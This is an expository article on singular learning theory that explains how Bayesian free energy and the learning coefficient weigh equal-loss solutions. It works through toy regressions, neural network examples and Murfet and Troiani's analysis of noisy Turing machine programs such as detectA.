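# How Bayesian free energy chooses between solutions with equal loss but different learning coefficients

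## Free energy, the learning coefficient and what counts as a mechanism

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many different parameter settings make the same predictions. Sumio Watanabe, a mathematician at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, began developing it around the turn of the century, and neural network researchers have since taken it up. Its central result is a formula for the free energy of a region of parameter space, which measures how much probability a Bayesian learner gives that region after seeing data. The formula's leading term depends on how well the region's best parameters fit the data. The next term depends on how slowly the fit worsens around those parameters, and it matters most when two regions fit equally well. A neural network can often solve the same task in more than one way, so the formula is relevant to which solution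 a Bayesian learner would end up with.

### The free energy of a region

A parametrised model is a family of probability distributions p(y | x, w), one for each list w of d numbers. In a neural network, w lists the weights, x is an input and y is an output. Suppose the data are n pairs (x, y) drawn independently from a true distribution q. The population loss L(w) is the expected value of −log p(y | x, w) under q, and the empirical loss L_n(w) is the average of the same quantity over the n pairs. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual training objectives, both fit this definition, as Lau, Furman and colleagues point out in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023).

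A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, a probability density φ(w) that expresses which parameters are plausible before any data arrive. Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior, whose density is proportional to φ(w) exp(−nL_n(w)). The exponential factor is simply the probability that w assigned to the outputs that in fact occurred. To find how much posterior weight a region U carries, one adds up this product over the region, and the local free energy is minus the logarithm of the total:

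F_n(U) = −log ∫_U φ(w) exp(−nL_n(w)) dw

Lower free energy means more posterior weight. The scale is logarithmic, so a drop of 1 multiplies the weight by e, about 2.7. Free energy is assigned to regions because a single point in a continuous space has posterior probability zero. A region therefore gets more weight if its parameters have lower loss or if it contains a larger volume of low-loss parameters.

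### The volume law

How many parameters are almost as good as the best one? Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, start from this question. They ask it of the population loss, since the empirical loss shifts with every new sample and would give a different answer each time. Take a minimum w₀ of L and a small neighbourhood around it, and let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters there whose loss exceeds L(w₀) by less than ε. As ε shrinks to zero, this volume follows the law

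V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient and the whole number m is the multiplicity. Three small losses, each with minimum value zero, show how the two numbers arise.

Let w be a single parameter between −1 and 1, with loss w². The loss is below ε when |w| is below √ε, which is an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2 and m = 1. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. When ε = 10⁻⁴, the two intervals have lengths 0.02 and 0.2, so the flatter loss has an interval ten times as long. When ε = 10⁻⁸, the lengths are 0.0002 and 0.02, and the ratio is a hundred. The ratio keeps growing as ε shrinks.

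The loss a²b² on the square where a and b both run from −1 to 1 behaves differently, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, uses it to introduce the multiplicity. Its minima fill both axes, which cross at the origin. The loss is below ε when |ab| is below √ε. If |a| is at most √ε, every b qualifies; for larger |a|, only those b with |b| below √ε/|a| do. Integrating over a gives an area of 2ε^(1/2) log(1/ε) + 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The exponent is the same as for w², even though this loss has two parameters instead of one. The crossing adds only the logarithm. Near a point on either axis away from the origin, the loss behaves like a constant times the square of one variable, so λ is still 1/2 but m is 1.

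Furman and Lau also interpret λ, when m = 1, as the number of extra bits needed to specify a parameter after halving an already small error. Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates does not change λ or m, although it can change the constant c.

### Regular and singular models

Classical statistics deals mostly with regular models. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is always positive definite. At a parameter that reproduces the true distribution, this matrix is the Hessian of the loss (the matrix of its second derivatives), so the loss curves upwards in every direction. Near such a minimum the loss is approximately quadratic, and the parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill an ellipsoid. Each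 of its d half-axes is proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), which gives λ = d/2 and m = 1. Steeper sides make c smaller but don't change the exponent, so λ is the same at every bowl-shaped minimum in a model and can't be used to rank them.

Neural networks are not regular. Many use a unit called the ReLU, which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) explains that such networks are singular because ReLU(x) equals ReLU(αx)/α for any positive α. Doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. The minimum is then part of a curve of equally good parameters, along which the second derivative of the loss is zero. Levine also mentions that if a column of one weight matrix is zero,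 the matching row of the matrix before it can take any values without changing the function. More generally, Watanabe counts any model with hierarchical layers, hidden variables or grammatical rules as singular.

Older estimates of free energy approximated the loss with a quadratic and divided by the determinant of the Hessian. In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) warn against doing this for neural networks, because the determinant is zero when the minimum has a flat direction.

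In one of Watanabe's examples, a neural network with three parameters has excess loss (ab + c)² + a²b⁴, and he obtains λ = 3/4, half the regular value d/2 = 3/2. A network with one hidden unit gives a loss of this form. The unit receives the input x through a weight b and turns bx into bx + b²x². A weight a carries the result to the output, and a direct link adds cx. The output is (ab + c)x + ab²x², and the function to learn is zero. The loss is zero on two lines, b = c = 0 and a = c = 0.

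### Watanabe's formula

Let w₀ be a minimum of the population loss in a region U, with learning coefficient λ and multiplicity m. Watanabe's free energy formula, in the local form that Lau and colleagues give, is

F_n(U) = nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1)

The term nL_n(w₀) measures fit and grows in proportion to the amount of data. The term λ log n penalizes regions that need precise parameters, and it is larger when good parameters thin out faster as the tolerance tightens. In a regular model with d parameters, it becomes (d/2) log n, which is the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for comparing statistical models. The log log n term slightly lowers the free energy when the multiplicity is above 1. With a million samples, log n is about 13.8 and log log n is about 2.6.

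O_p(1) is a remainder that stays bounded in probability as n grows. It includes the constant c, the noise of the particular sample and the effect of the prior. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which extends the formula to reinforcement learning agents, notes that the prior enters only at this constant order but can still matter a good deal when n is small.

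The penalty follows from the volume law if we ignore sampling noise and replace L_n with L. With K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀) as the excess loss, taking the factor exp(−nL(w₀)) out of the integral leaves the integral of φ(w) exp(−nK(w)). The exponential is close to 1 where K is well below 1/n and close to 0 where K is well above it, so the integral is roughly the prior density at w₀ times V(1/n), the volume of parameters whose loss is within 1/n of the minimum. By the volume law, this is proportional to n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1), and its negative logarithm is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a constant. For the loss w², the approximation gets the power of n right but not the constant, since V(1/n) is 2/√n and the integral of exp(−nw²) over the whole line is √π/√n, or about 1.77/√n.

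Adding the noise back is the hard part. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, writes n times the empirical excess loss as nK − √(nK) ξ_n, where ξ_n is a random fluctuation with mean zero. Most of the integral comes from the region where nK is around 1, and there the noise term is about the size of ξ_n. If ξ_n stays bounded, the noise can therefore change the free energy only by a bounded amount. But ξ_n is defined by dividing by √K, which gives zero over zero at the minimum.

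Watanabe gets round this with Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities, which supplies new coordinates u in which K becomes a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) ··· u_d^(2k_d). The prior and the change of volume together contribute a factor |u₁^(h₁) ··· u_d^(h_d)|. In these coordinates the division is well defined and ξ_n converges to a Gaussian process. The exponents also give the two invariants: λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all coordinates, and m is the largest number of coordinates that share this value at a single point. The loss w⁴ is already in the required form, with k = 2 and h = 0, so λ = 1/4. For a²b², both coordinates give 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

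The formula needs conditions.

- The log-likelihood ratio log p(y | x, w₀)/p(y | x, w), and with it the loss, must be an analytic function of w, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point. The ReLU has a corner at zero, so networks built from it can fail this condition as it stands. Lau and colleagues stress that the theory's technical assumptions are sufficient and not necessary, and that most of them can be relaxed case by case.
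- The minimum w₀ must lie inside the region, with positive prior density there, and no other equally good parameter in the region may have a smaller λ. If one did, that parameter would set the penalty.
- The mean of the squared log-likelihood ratio must be at most a constant times its mean, which is K(w). This is what keeps ξ_n under control. It holds whenever the model is regular or can represent the true distribution exactly, and it can fail when neither is the case.

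### What a mechanism is

A mechanism is the procedure by which a set of parameters turns inputs into outputs, while the input-output function is only the resulting table of answers. For example, a program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to N could start at zero and add each number in turn, or it could compute N(N + 1)/2. Both methods give the same answer for every N, so nobody can tell from the answers alone which one a program uses. But the methods have little in common internally, and errors in them have different effects. Starting the running total at 1 by mistake makes every answer too large by 1, whereas changing the 2 in the formula to a 3 makes every answer too small by a third.

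Neural networks often show a weaker version of this. Levine observes that two mechanisms can agree on all inputs of the kind seen in training and disagree on others, so testing them on more inputs of that kind will not separate them. These mechanisms compute different functions, and a test on inputs where they disagree would show it. The strict case, in which the outputs never differ, reveals more about what the posterior responds to.

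In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) study the strict case for Turing machines, an idealised model of computer programs. They consider two machines that both solve a task without error, so L_n is the same for both on every dataset. The fit terms are then equal, and for large n the machine with the smaller λ has the larger share of the posterior. They conclude that the posterior can give different weight to different implementations of the same function, though they expect lower-order terms to matter too in problems of this kind. *Patterning* (2026) calls the same principle "internal model selection" and describes λ as determining which algorithm the posterior favours among those with equal loss.

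Watanabe's three-parameter network is a small example of a model with equal-loss solutions that have different learning coefficients. On the line where b and c are zero, the hidden unit receives no input. On the line where a and c are zero, the unit receives input but doesn't affect the output. The network outputs zero for every x on both lines. Away from the origin, where the lines cross, λ = 3/4 on the first line and λ = 1 on the second, because the excess loss behaves like c'² + b⁴ near the first and c'² + a² near the second, up to constant factors, with c' = ab + c. The posterior weight around a point on the first line therefore shrinks more slowly as data accumulate.

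The posterior gives more weight to the first way of silencing a hidden unit than to the second, because more of the parameters near the first line give outputs close to zero. Bayes' rule uses only the outputs of parameters near each line. People can agree on this calculation and still disagree about whether the geometry of the loss lets the posterior distinguish the two mechanisms, or whether it only gives unequal weight to mechanisms with identical outputs.

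## The posterior odds between two solutions of equal loss

Let A and B be small regions around two minima of the loss. The posterior weight of a region is proportional to exp(−F_n), so the odds of A over B are exp(F_n(B) − F_n(A)). Watanabe's formula gives both free energies, and we can subtract one from the other. If the two minima compute the same function, their empirical losses agree on every dataset and the nL_n terms cancel. For large n this leaves

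odds of A over B ≈ (C_A / C_B) · n^(λ_B − λ_A) · (log n)^(m_A − m_B)

The constants C_A and C_B do not depend on n. Each is the product of the prior density at its minimum, the constant c from the volume law at that minimum, and Γ(λ + 1), where the gamma function Γ extends the factorial to fractions. The expression uses the expected loss, so it omits sampling noise, which multiplies the odds by a random factor that stays bounded in probability as n grows.

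Statisticians have long used free energy to choose between models. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) uses it to compare regions of a single model, as Watanabe suggested.

If λ_A is smaller than λ_B, the odds for A grow as a power of n. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, derives the same power in an economic model of someone whose experience fits several explanations equally well. Jin also proves that for any open set containing all the best-fitting parameters with the smallest λ, the posterior probability outside the set eventually falls below n^(−ε), for some positive ε that depends on the set. The posterior probability of A, the more degenerate solution, therefore tends to one, while B's stays positive at every finite n and shrinks only polynomially. If B had higher loss, its probability would shrink exponentially.

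### A regression with two ways to compute zero

Suppose a model predicts y = g(w)x + noise, where w is a single parameter, the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, the mean of x² is 1, and

g(w) = (w + 1)(w − 1)²

Suppose also that y is pure noise, so the function to learn is zero. Both w = −1 and w = 1 compute it exactly. The expected excess loss is g(w)²/2, or (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴/2. Close to w = −1, the factor (w − 1)⁴ is about 16, so the excess loss is about 8(w + 1)² and λ = 1/2. Close to w = 1, the factor (w + 1)² is about 4, so the excess loss is about 2(w − 1)⁴ and λ = 1/4. The difference in λ comes from the squared factor (w − 1)² in g, not from the zero function.

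With a flat prior, each solution's posterior weight is proportional to an integral over the region around it. Near w = −1, the integral of exp(−8nu²) over u is √(π/(8n)), or about 0.63 n^(−1/2). Near w = 1, the integral of exp(−2nu⁴) is 2Γ(5/4)/(2n)^(1/4), or about 1.52 n^(−1/4). The odds in favour of w = 1 are therefore about 2.4 n^(1/4).

At n = 10⁴ the odds are roughly 24 to 1, so the solution at w = −1 still has about 4% of the weight. At n = 10⁶ the odds are 77 to 1, and its weight is about 1.3%. Odds of a thousand to one would require nearly 3 × 10¹⁰ samples, because multiplying the odds by ten requires ten thousand times as much data.

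The widths of the two regions where nK is below 1 explain the numbers. At n = 10⁴, the region around w = −1 is about 0.007 wide, and the region around w = 1 is about 0.17 wide.

The tutorial *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks Obey Occam's Razor* uses the same curve with twice the loss, and numerical integration there gives the region around w = 1 the lower free energy at every n shown. Its author warns that the example hides the random fluctuations and the smaller terms of the formula. In this regression the fluctuations are easy to put back. Let z be the sum of x times the noise over the sample, divided by √n. For large n, z is approximately a standard normal variable, and the slope that best fits the sample is z/√n, so z measures how many standard errors that slope lies from zero. The exponent in each integral changes from −ng²/2 to −ng²/2 + √n·g·z. Doing the two integrals again gives these odds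 for w = 1:

| z | odds at n = 10⁴ | odds at n = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.8 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 24 | 77 |
| 1 | 29 | 90 |
| 2 | 23 | 71 |

The middle row matches the calculation with the expected loss. The table is lopsided because g is never negative near w = 1. When the sample slopes downwards by chance, some parameters near w = −1 fit that slope, but none near w = 1 do. At n = 10⁴, the order reverses when z is below about −2.25, which happens in roughly one sample in eighty. Each row still grows as n^(1/4), so the noise changes the multiplier but not the exponent. Jin's proof covers the general case by showing that the corresponding fluctuation grows no faster than √(log log n), which is too slow to offset a power of n.

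### Larger gaps

A gap of 1/4 between learning coefficients is about as small as examples get. With a gap of 5 and a million samples, the power of n contributes a factor of (10⁶)⁵ = 10³⁰ to the posterior odds.

According to Jin's analysis, in the simplest cases λ is a sum over the conditions a parameter must meet exactly to fit best. A condition adds 1/2 if the loss rises with the square of any violation (quadratic), and 1/4 if it rises with the fourth power (quartic). One solution's λ could therefore be 5 higher than another's because it has ten more quadratic conditions, or because twenty of its conditions are quadratic where the other's are quartic. Neither difference would be unusual in a network with millions of weights.

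Several papers on neural networks therefore keep only the λ term. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) writes the logarithm of the odds as the loss difference times n, plus the difference in λ times log n, plus a remainder of order log log n. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) explicitly assumes that the lower-order terms of the two solutions cancel. *Patterning* includes the same remainder but concludes that at equal loss the difference in λ settles the preference "entirely". The difference in λ does determine the direction in which the odds eventually move, but the remainder can also affect the odds at a given n, even if both values of λ are exact.

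### What can reverse the order

**Local shape.** An example from Jin shows how much the constants can matter. A worker explains her poor results by her ability q and her circumstances s, each between 0 and 1. Her model predicts two measurements with means q(s − 1/2) and q(q − s) and unit noise. (Jin uses a general constant in place of 1/2.) Both true means are zero. The model fits perfectly if q = 0, whatever s is, which means she has no ability. It also fits perfectly if q and s are both 1/2, which means she has some ability but her circumstances cancel it out.

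The excess loss is q²[(s − 1/2)² + (q − s)²]/2. The parameters that nearly fit form a thin strip along the line q = 0, where λ = 1/2, and an ellipse around the point (1/2, 1/2), where λ = 1. The odds for the line therefore grow as n^(1/2), but the loss rises slowly around the point, which enlarges the ellipse and lowers these odds. With a flat prior, the integrals over the strip and the ellipse are about 2.4 n^(−1/2) and 25/n, so the odds for the line are about 0.095 n^(1/2). At n = 10⁴ the odds are about 9.5 to 1, whereas the factor n^(1/2) alone is 100.

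The effect can be far greater in a large network. Suppose the loss rises quadratically in 1,000 directions around each of two solutions, and twice as steeply in every one of them around the more degenerate solution. The low-loss region around that solution is then narrower by a factor of √2 in each of these directions, which reduces its volume by a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. A gap of 5 in λ would outweigh this only at about n = 10³⁰. The remainder in Watanabe's formula stays bounded as data accumulate in a fixed model, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is small when the model is large.

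The random part of the remainder can also grow with the size of the model. Levine notes that for a regular model with d parameters, it is minus half a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom. For d = 1,000, its standard deviation is about 22. By comparison, a gap of 5 between learning coefficients contributes 69 to the log odds at a million samples. Two solutions fitted to the same data would share some of this noise, so part of it would cancel in their odds.

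A smooth prior that is positive everywhere multiplies the posterior odds by the ratio of its densities at the two solutions. If we replace the flat prior in the regression example with a Gaussian centred on w = −1 with standard deviation 1, the prior density is about 7 times lower at w = 1 than at w = −1, and w = 1 becomes the more probable solution before n reaches 100. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the density is about 3,000 times lower, and the two solutions don't become equally probable until n is about two trillion. Both priors favour w = 1 in the limit of large n, but at a million samples the wider prior favours w = 1 and the narrower one favours w = −1.

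A prior density that falls to zero at one of the solutions can permanently reverse which solution the posterior favors. Jin handles such cases with a version of λ that takes the prior into account. If the density near w = 1 is proportional to (w − 1)², the weight there is proportional to the integral of u² exp(−2nu⁴), where u = w − 1, and shrinks as n^(−3/4). The weight near w = −1 shrinks more slowly, as n^(−1/2), so that solution comes to dominate.

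Each extra unit of multiplicity multiplies a solution's weight by log n. At n = 10⁶ that is a factor of about 14, which has the same effect as lowering λ by 0.19. A higher multiplicity can therefore offset a slightly larger λ until n is very large, but any positive power of n eventually outgrows any power of log n. If two solutions have the same λ, the odds in favor of the one with higher multiplicity grow without bound. For example, the loss a²b² is zero on both axes, and the odds favoring a small square around the origin over one around any other point on an axis grow as log n.

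Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. If a solution has 100 hidden units in that layer and they all differ, it therefore has 100! symmetric copies in parameter space. These copies have the same loss, λ and local shape, and the same prior density if the prior treats the units alike.

Since all the copies use the same mechanism, a comparison of mechanisms should add their weights. Adding K equal weights lowers the free energy by log K. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) gives the general bound that the free energy of K combined regions is at most log K below that of the best one. For 100! copies, log K is about 364, which at a million samples equals the effect of a gap of about 26 in λ.

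The copies cancel from the odds if both solutions have the same number of them, but the numbers can differ. Suppose one solution uses all 100 units and the other uses only 50, leaving 50 idle. If the second solution's region already includes every setting of the idle units, swapping two of them gives nothing new. That solution then has 100!/50! copies instead of 100!, and the logarithm of its count is about 215, which is 148 lower. At a million samples, a λ lower by 10.7 would offset this difference. Idle units do tend to lower λ, because their weights need less precision. If λ were lower by 5, the solution with idle units would need about 8 × 10¹² samples to make up the shortfall, all else being equal.

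Murfet and Troiani include both the log log n term and the constants in their caution about Turing machines, and they call their emphasis on the learning coefficient "an appropriate starting point for the theory but not the complete story". They also point out that the main competition may not be between the two exact solutions, because a machine that makes some mistakes but has a small λ can have higher posterior probability than an exact one at small to moderate n. The posterior then moves to a different region as data accumulate, and *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* notes that such jumps make it hard to tell whether learning has gone wrong.

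For a fixed model and a positive prior, all of these effects except multiplicity are constant or bounded factors. If such a factor favours the less degenerate solution by C to 1, the more degenerate one reaches even odds at about n = C^(1/Δλ), where Δλ is the gap in learning coefficients. A factor of 100 takes 10⁸ samples to offset when the gap is 1/4, but only about three when the gap is 5. Three samples are too few for a large-n formula to be reliable, but the example shows how strongly the required sample size depends on the gap.

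### Where a solution's region ends

The odds so far compare two regions, so they can depend on where we draw the boundary between them. A region's λ is that of its most degenerate best-fitting point, because the weight around that point shrinks most slowly as the sample size grows. In the regression example, the excess loss rises to about 0.7 between w = −1 and w = 1. With as few as 100 samples, almost no posterior weight lies near the middle, so any boundary there gives practically the same odds.

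The boundary matters much more when a path of constant loss joins the solutions. Watanabe's three-parameter network, with excess loss (ab + c)² + a²b⁴, has such a path. On the line b = c = 0, the hidden unit receives no input and λ = 3/4. On the line a = c = 0, the hidden unit has no effect on the output, and λ = 1 except at the origin. The lines cross at the origin, so a network could move along the second line to the origin and then along the first without changing its loss.

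Suppose we cut parameter space by the size of b. Parameters with |b| below some threshold δ count as "no input", and the rest count as "no output". Let a and b run from −1 to 1 with a flat prior, and use the expected loss. For a fixed b that is not too small, integrating over a and c gives a weight of π/(nb²). Adding this up over |b| from δ to 1 gives a total of 2π(1/δ − 1)/n for the "no output" region. It shrinks as 1/n, as λ = 1 requires, but its constant grows without limit as δ approaches zero. The odds for "no input" work out to

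(2.05 n^(1/4) − 1/δ) / (1/δ − 1)

as long as δ is well above n^(−1/4). At a million samples, the odds are about 63 to 1 when δ = 0.5 and 6 to 1 when δ = 0.1. When δ = 0.03, the approximation fails and the exact integral gives odds of about 1 to 1. The posterior is the same in all three cases. For any fixed δ the odds eventually grow as n^(1/4), but at a given n they can take very different values depending on the cut.

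We could equally well divide the parameters by the size of a, counting those with |a| below 0.1 as "no output". This region includes the origin, where λ is 3/4. Both regions now have the same exponent, and the odds for "no input" settle near 2.2 to 1 as the data grows, whereas under the first division the posterior comes to favour one mechanism overwhelmingly. The two divisions disagree about parameters where a and b are both small. There the unit receives almost no input and has almost no effect on the output, so it is unclear which mechanism the network is using.

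Jin proposes dividing the best-fitting parameters into finitely many connected, smooth pieces, each with a single value of λ, and splitting only where necessary. Here the whole first line, including the origin, would be one piece, and the second line would become two pieces, one on each side of the origin. This resolves the ambiguity about the crossing by assigning it to the more degenerate solution. We must still choose δ, which sets how far around each line to look, because a line has no volume and therefore no posterior weight of its own. Each piece also may not correspond to one mechanism, because the rule sorts parameters by the geometry of the loss and not by how the network computes its output.

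## The case that the posterior distinguishes algorithms

Murfet and Troiani argue that λ is related to how a program works, at least for Turing machines, even though the loss depends only on a model's outputs. In their view, which they call structural Bayesianism, the posterior depends on a solution's internal structure as well as its predictions, so it concentrates on programs that "not only predict well but predict properly".

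Disturbing part of a device and watching its output can reveal how the device works. Similarly, the parameters near a solution implement slightly altered versions of its program, and whether an alteration changes the output depends on how the program uses the altered part. The learning coefficient λ measures how quickly the volume of low-loss parameters around the solution shrinks as the loss tolerance decreases. Two programs that give identical outputs when unaltered can therefore have different values of λ if they respond differently to alterations.

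### Turning programs into points

A Turing machine has a tape of symbols, a head that sits over one square of the tape, and a current state. Its code is a table that gives a symbol to write, a new state and a move (left, right or stay) for each combination of symbol and state.

Murfet and Troiani's main example is a task called detectA, which is to decide whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. The machine starts in the state "reject" with its head on the first letter, and its answer is the state it is in after a fixed number of steps. They give two machines that solve it:

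| Symbol, state | detectA(0) | detectA(1) |
|---|---|---|
| blank, reject | blank, reject, stay | B, reject, right |
| blank, accept | blank, accept, stay | blank, accept, left |
| A, reject | A, accept, stay | blank, accept, left |
| A, accept | A, accept, stay | blank, accept, left |
| B, reject | B, reject, right | blank, reject, right |
| B, accept | B, accept, stay | blank, accept, left |

Both machines move right past the Bs and accept when they reach an A. The first then stays there, while the second erases letters and moves left.

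With three symbols, two states and three moves, each row has 18 possible contents, so there are 18⁶ possible tables, or about 34 million. These tables are isolated points, but a volume law requires a continuous space, so Murfet and Troiani replace each entry with a probability distribution over its possible values, which gives a noisy code. Each row is then described by five numbers: the probabilities of the two wrong symbols, the one wrong state and the two wrong moves. Six rows give a 30-dimensional space, and an exact program is a point where all 30 error probabilities are zero.

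A universal Turing machine, which can run other machines from their code, executes the noisy code. It stores the table on a separate tape. Each time it looks up an entry, it draws a new sample from that entry's distribution, so it may read the same entry correctly one time and incorrectly the next. The noise affects only the code, not the input string.

Let p(x, w) be the probability that the noisy code w gives the wrong answer on input x. Murfet and Troiani define

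H(w) = E[p(x, w)²]

where the average runs over the inputs. They use H because it is a polynomial, which makes it easier to analyse than the loss. Close to an exact program, the excess loss lies between two constant multiples of H, so H has the same λ and m.

This assumes that each recorded answer is wrong with some small probability. Without that assumption, the excess loss on each input would be −log(1 − p), which is about p when p is small. With it, the excess loss is proportional to p² once p is well below the rate of wrong records, so every λ is half as large. If wrong records are so rare that the sample is unlikely to contain any, the posterior at that sample size still behaves as if λ had the larger value. The order of the programs by λ is the same either way.

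An exact program sits at a corner of the parameter space because error probabilities can't be negative. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) lists hypotheses for Watanabe's formula that allow edges and corners, as long as analytic inequalities describe them. The volume V(ε) then includes only parameters inside the space, and this affects which features of a program can lower λ.

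### Error syndromes and influence functions

An error syndrome is a full record of which readings went wrong in a run, and how. Its weight is the number of errors. Given the syndrome, the rest of the run is deterministic, so p(x, w) is the total probability of the syndromes that lead to a wrong answer on x.

Number the error types from 1 to d, so that w_i is the probability of error type i. The influence function g_i(x) counts the ways in which a single error of type i can make the answer wrong on input x. There can be several ways because the universal machine may use the same entry several times. To first order, each of them contributes w_i to the probability of a wrong answer, so near the exact program

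p(x, w) ≈ g₁(x)w₁ + ... + g_d(x)w_d

Squaring this and averaging over the inputs gives H to second order. The coefficients are averages of products of influence functions, which gives Murfet and Troiani's identity for the Hessian:

(1/2) ∂²H/∂w_i∂w_j = E[g_i g_j]

The Hessian H is invertible only if no influence function is a weighted sum of the others, so each part of the code must affect the answers in its own way. If a single error of some type never changes an answer, its influence function is zero and H has no curvature in that direction. If two error types corrupt the answers to the same inputs equally often, H has no curvature in the direction that raises one probability and lowers the other by the same amount.

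The second case doesn't lower λ in the space of noisy codes. For example, H = (w₁ + w₂)² when two types of error have the same effect. On the whole plane, H is zero along the line w₁ = −w₂, and λ is 1/2. But w₁ and w₂ are probabilities, so they can't be negative and can't cancel. The allowed parameters with H below ε form a triangle of area ε/2, so λ is 1, the same as for two error types with unrelated effects. In general, every error type that can spoil an answer by itself adds at least 1/2 to λ, even if it duplicates another, so λ can be below d/2 only if some single errors are harmless.

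The Hessian covers only single errors. Murfet and Troiani show that every higher coefficient in the expansion of H also comes from counts of syndromes with more errors. This supports their claim that the geometry reflects how the program runs. They say that most other ways of making programs continuous would lack this precise connection, because a small change in a parameter need not correspond to a meaningful disturbance of the run.

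The example of control flow shows how structure can appear in the Hessian. A program first sorts its inputs into two groups, then handles each group with separate rows of the table. An error in one group's rows can't affect answers in the other group. The product g_i g_j is therefore zero on every input when i and j belong to different groups, so the Hessian has blocks of zeros. These zeros reflect the branching but need not affect λ. If the Hessian is invertible, λ is d/2 with or without them, so the leading terms of the free energy don't depend on the branching.

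### Why error correction lowers the learning coefficient

Suppose a program needs one bit from its code, and the universal machine misreads that bit with probability w. If the program reads the bit once, its answer is wrong with probability w. Then H = w² and λ = 1/2.

Now suppose the program uses three readings of the same bit and takes the majority. Its answer is wrong only if at least two readings are wrong, which has probability 3w² − 2w³. Then H ≈ 9w⁴ and λ = 1/4. When every reading is correct, the two programs give the same answer.

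To compare their posterior weights, we put both programs in one model and let a switch that the machine never misreads select between them. If 5% of the recorded answers are wrong and the prior is flat, the odds in favor of the voting program are about n^(1/4), or 10 to 1 at ten thousand samples, ignoring sampling noise. The voting program gains weight because it tolerates a much larger error probability. At that sample size, the posterior spreads over values of w up to about 0.03 for the voting program and 0.003 for the other.

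Murfet and Troiani prove a general bound. Choose d types of error, and assume that no others occur. Suppose the program still gives the right answer on every input whenever a run contains at most r of these errors. Then

λ ≤ d / (2(r + 1))

A wrong answer requires at least r + 1 errors, so its probability is at most a constant times the (r + 1)th power of the largest w_i. H is at most a constant times the square of that power, so it is below ε whenever every w_i is below a constant times ε^(1/(2(r+1))). These parameters fill a box whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/(2(r+1))), so λ is at most d/(2(r+1)). With r = 0 the bound is d/2, the value for a regular model.

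The choice of error types matters because no program can correct all of them. The answer is the state after the last step, so a program cannot correct an error that the universal machine makes in reading the new state at that step. When all errors are possible, r is therefore zero and the bound is no better than d/2. Murfet and Troiani state the result for a restricted space, which they call a face, and say that it does not by itself apply to λ in the full space.

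They also caution that majority voting may help only when the voting mechanism is safe from errors. Suppose the machine in the example can also misread the switch, with probability u. The voting program then sometimes falls back on a single reading, and its answer is wrong with probability about 3w² + uw. The area where this probability is below a small δ is proportional to δ log(1/δ). H is the square of this probability, so δ corresponds to √ε, which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The single-reading program has λ = 1/2 and m = 1. With switch errors possible, the two programs therefore have the same λ, and the odds for voting grow only as log n.

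### The two detectA machines

Murfet and Troiani apply the bound to detectA(0), which they run for two steps on the six strings A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB, each equally likely. They check all 30 error types by hand. For 24 of the types, no single error changes the answer. The six types that can change the answer are a wrong new state in the rows for (blank, reject), (A, reject), (A, accept) and (B, reject), and the two wrong moves in the row for (B, reject).

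Many of the 24 are harmless because the machine doesn't use the entry. For example, the head never starts on a blank, so what the machine would write on one in the first step doesn't matter. Others are harmless because the machine has already accepted and every relevant row keeps it in that state. Even the six sensitive types have harmless occurrences. On a string that starts with A, the universal machine may misread the new state as "reject" while it looks for the next matching row. It can then wrongly match the row for (A, reject), but that row also makes it accept.

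If we allow only the 24 harmless types, the program corrects any single error, so r = 1 and the bound on λ is 24/4 = 6, compared with λ = 12 for a regular model with 24 parameters. The machine doesn't correct every pair of errors, though. On the input A, it can write a B over the A and then misread the row for (B, accept) as an instruction to reject.

The true value of λ on this face is much lower than 6. In two steps on these six strings, the universal machine can give a wrong answer only if there is an error in one of seven table entries: the six new states and the move in the row for (B, reject). If it reads those seven correctly, a string that starts with A puts it in the accept state, and it stays there whichever row it matches next. A string that starts with B leaves it in the reject state on the second square, and the matching row gives the correct answer. The seven entries account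 for eight of the 30 error types, and only two of the eight are among the 24 on the face. H on the face is therefore at most a constant times (w_i + w_j)², where i and j are those two types, so λ is at most 1.

The same reasoning gives λ ≤ 4 in the full 30-dimensional space, where a regular model would have λ = 15. λ is also at least 3, because each of the six sensitive types can make an answer wrong by itself. Including the harmful combinations of two and three errors gives λ = 4 exactly.

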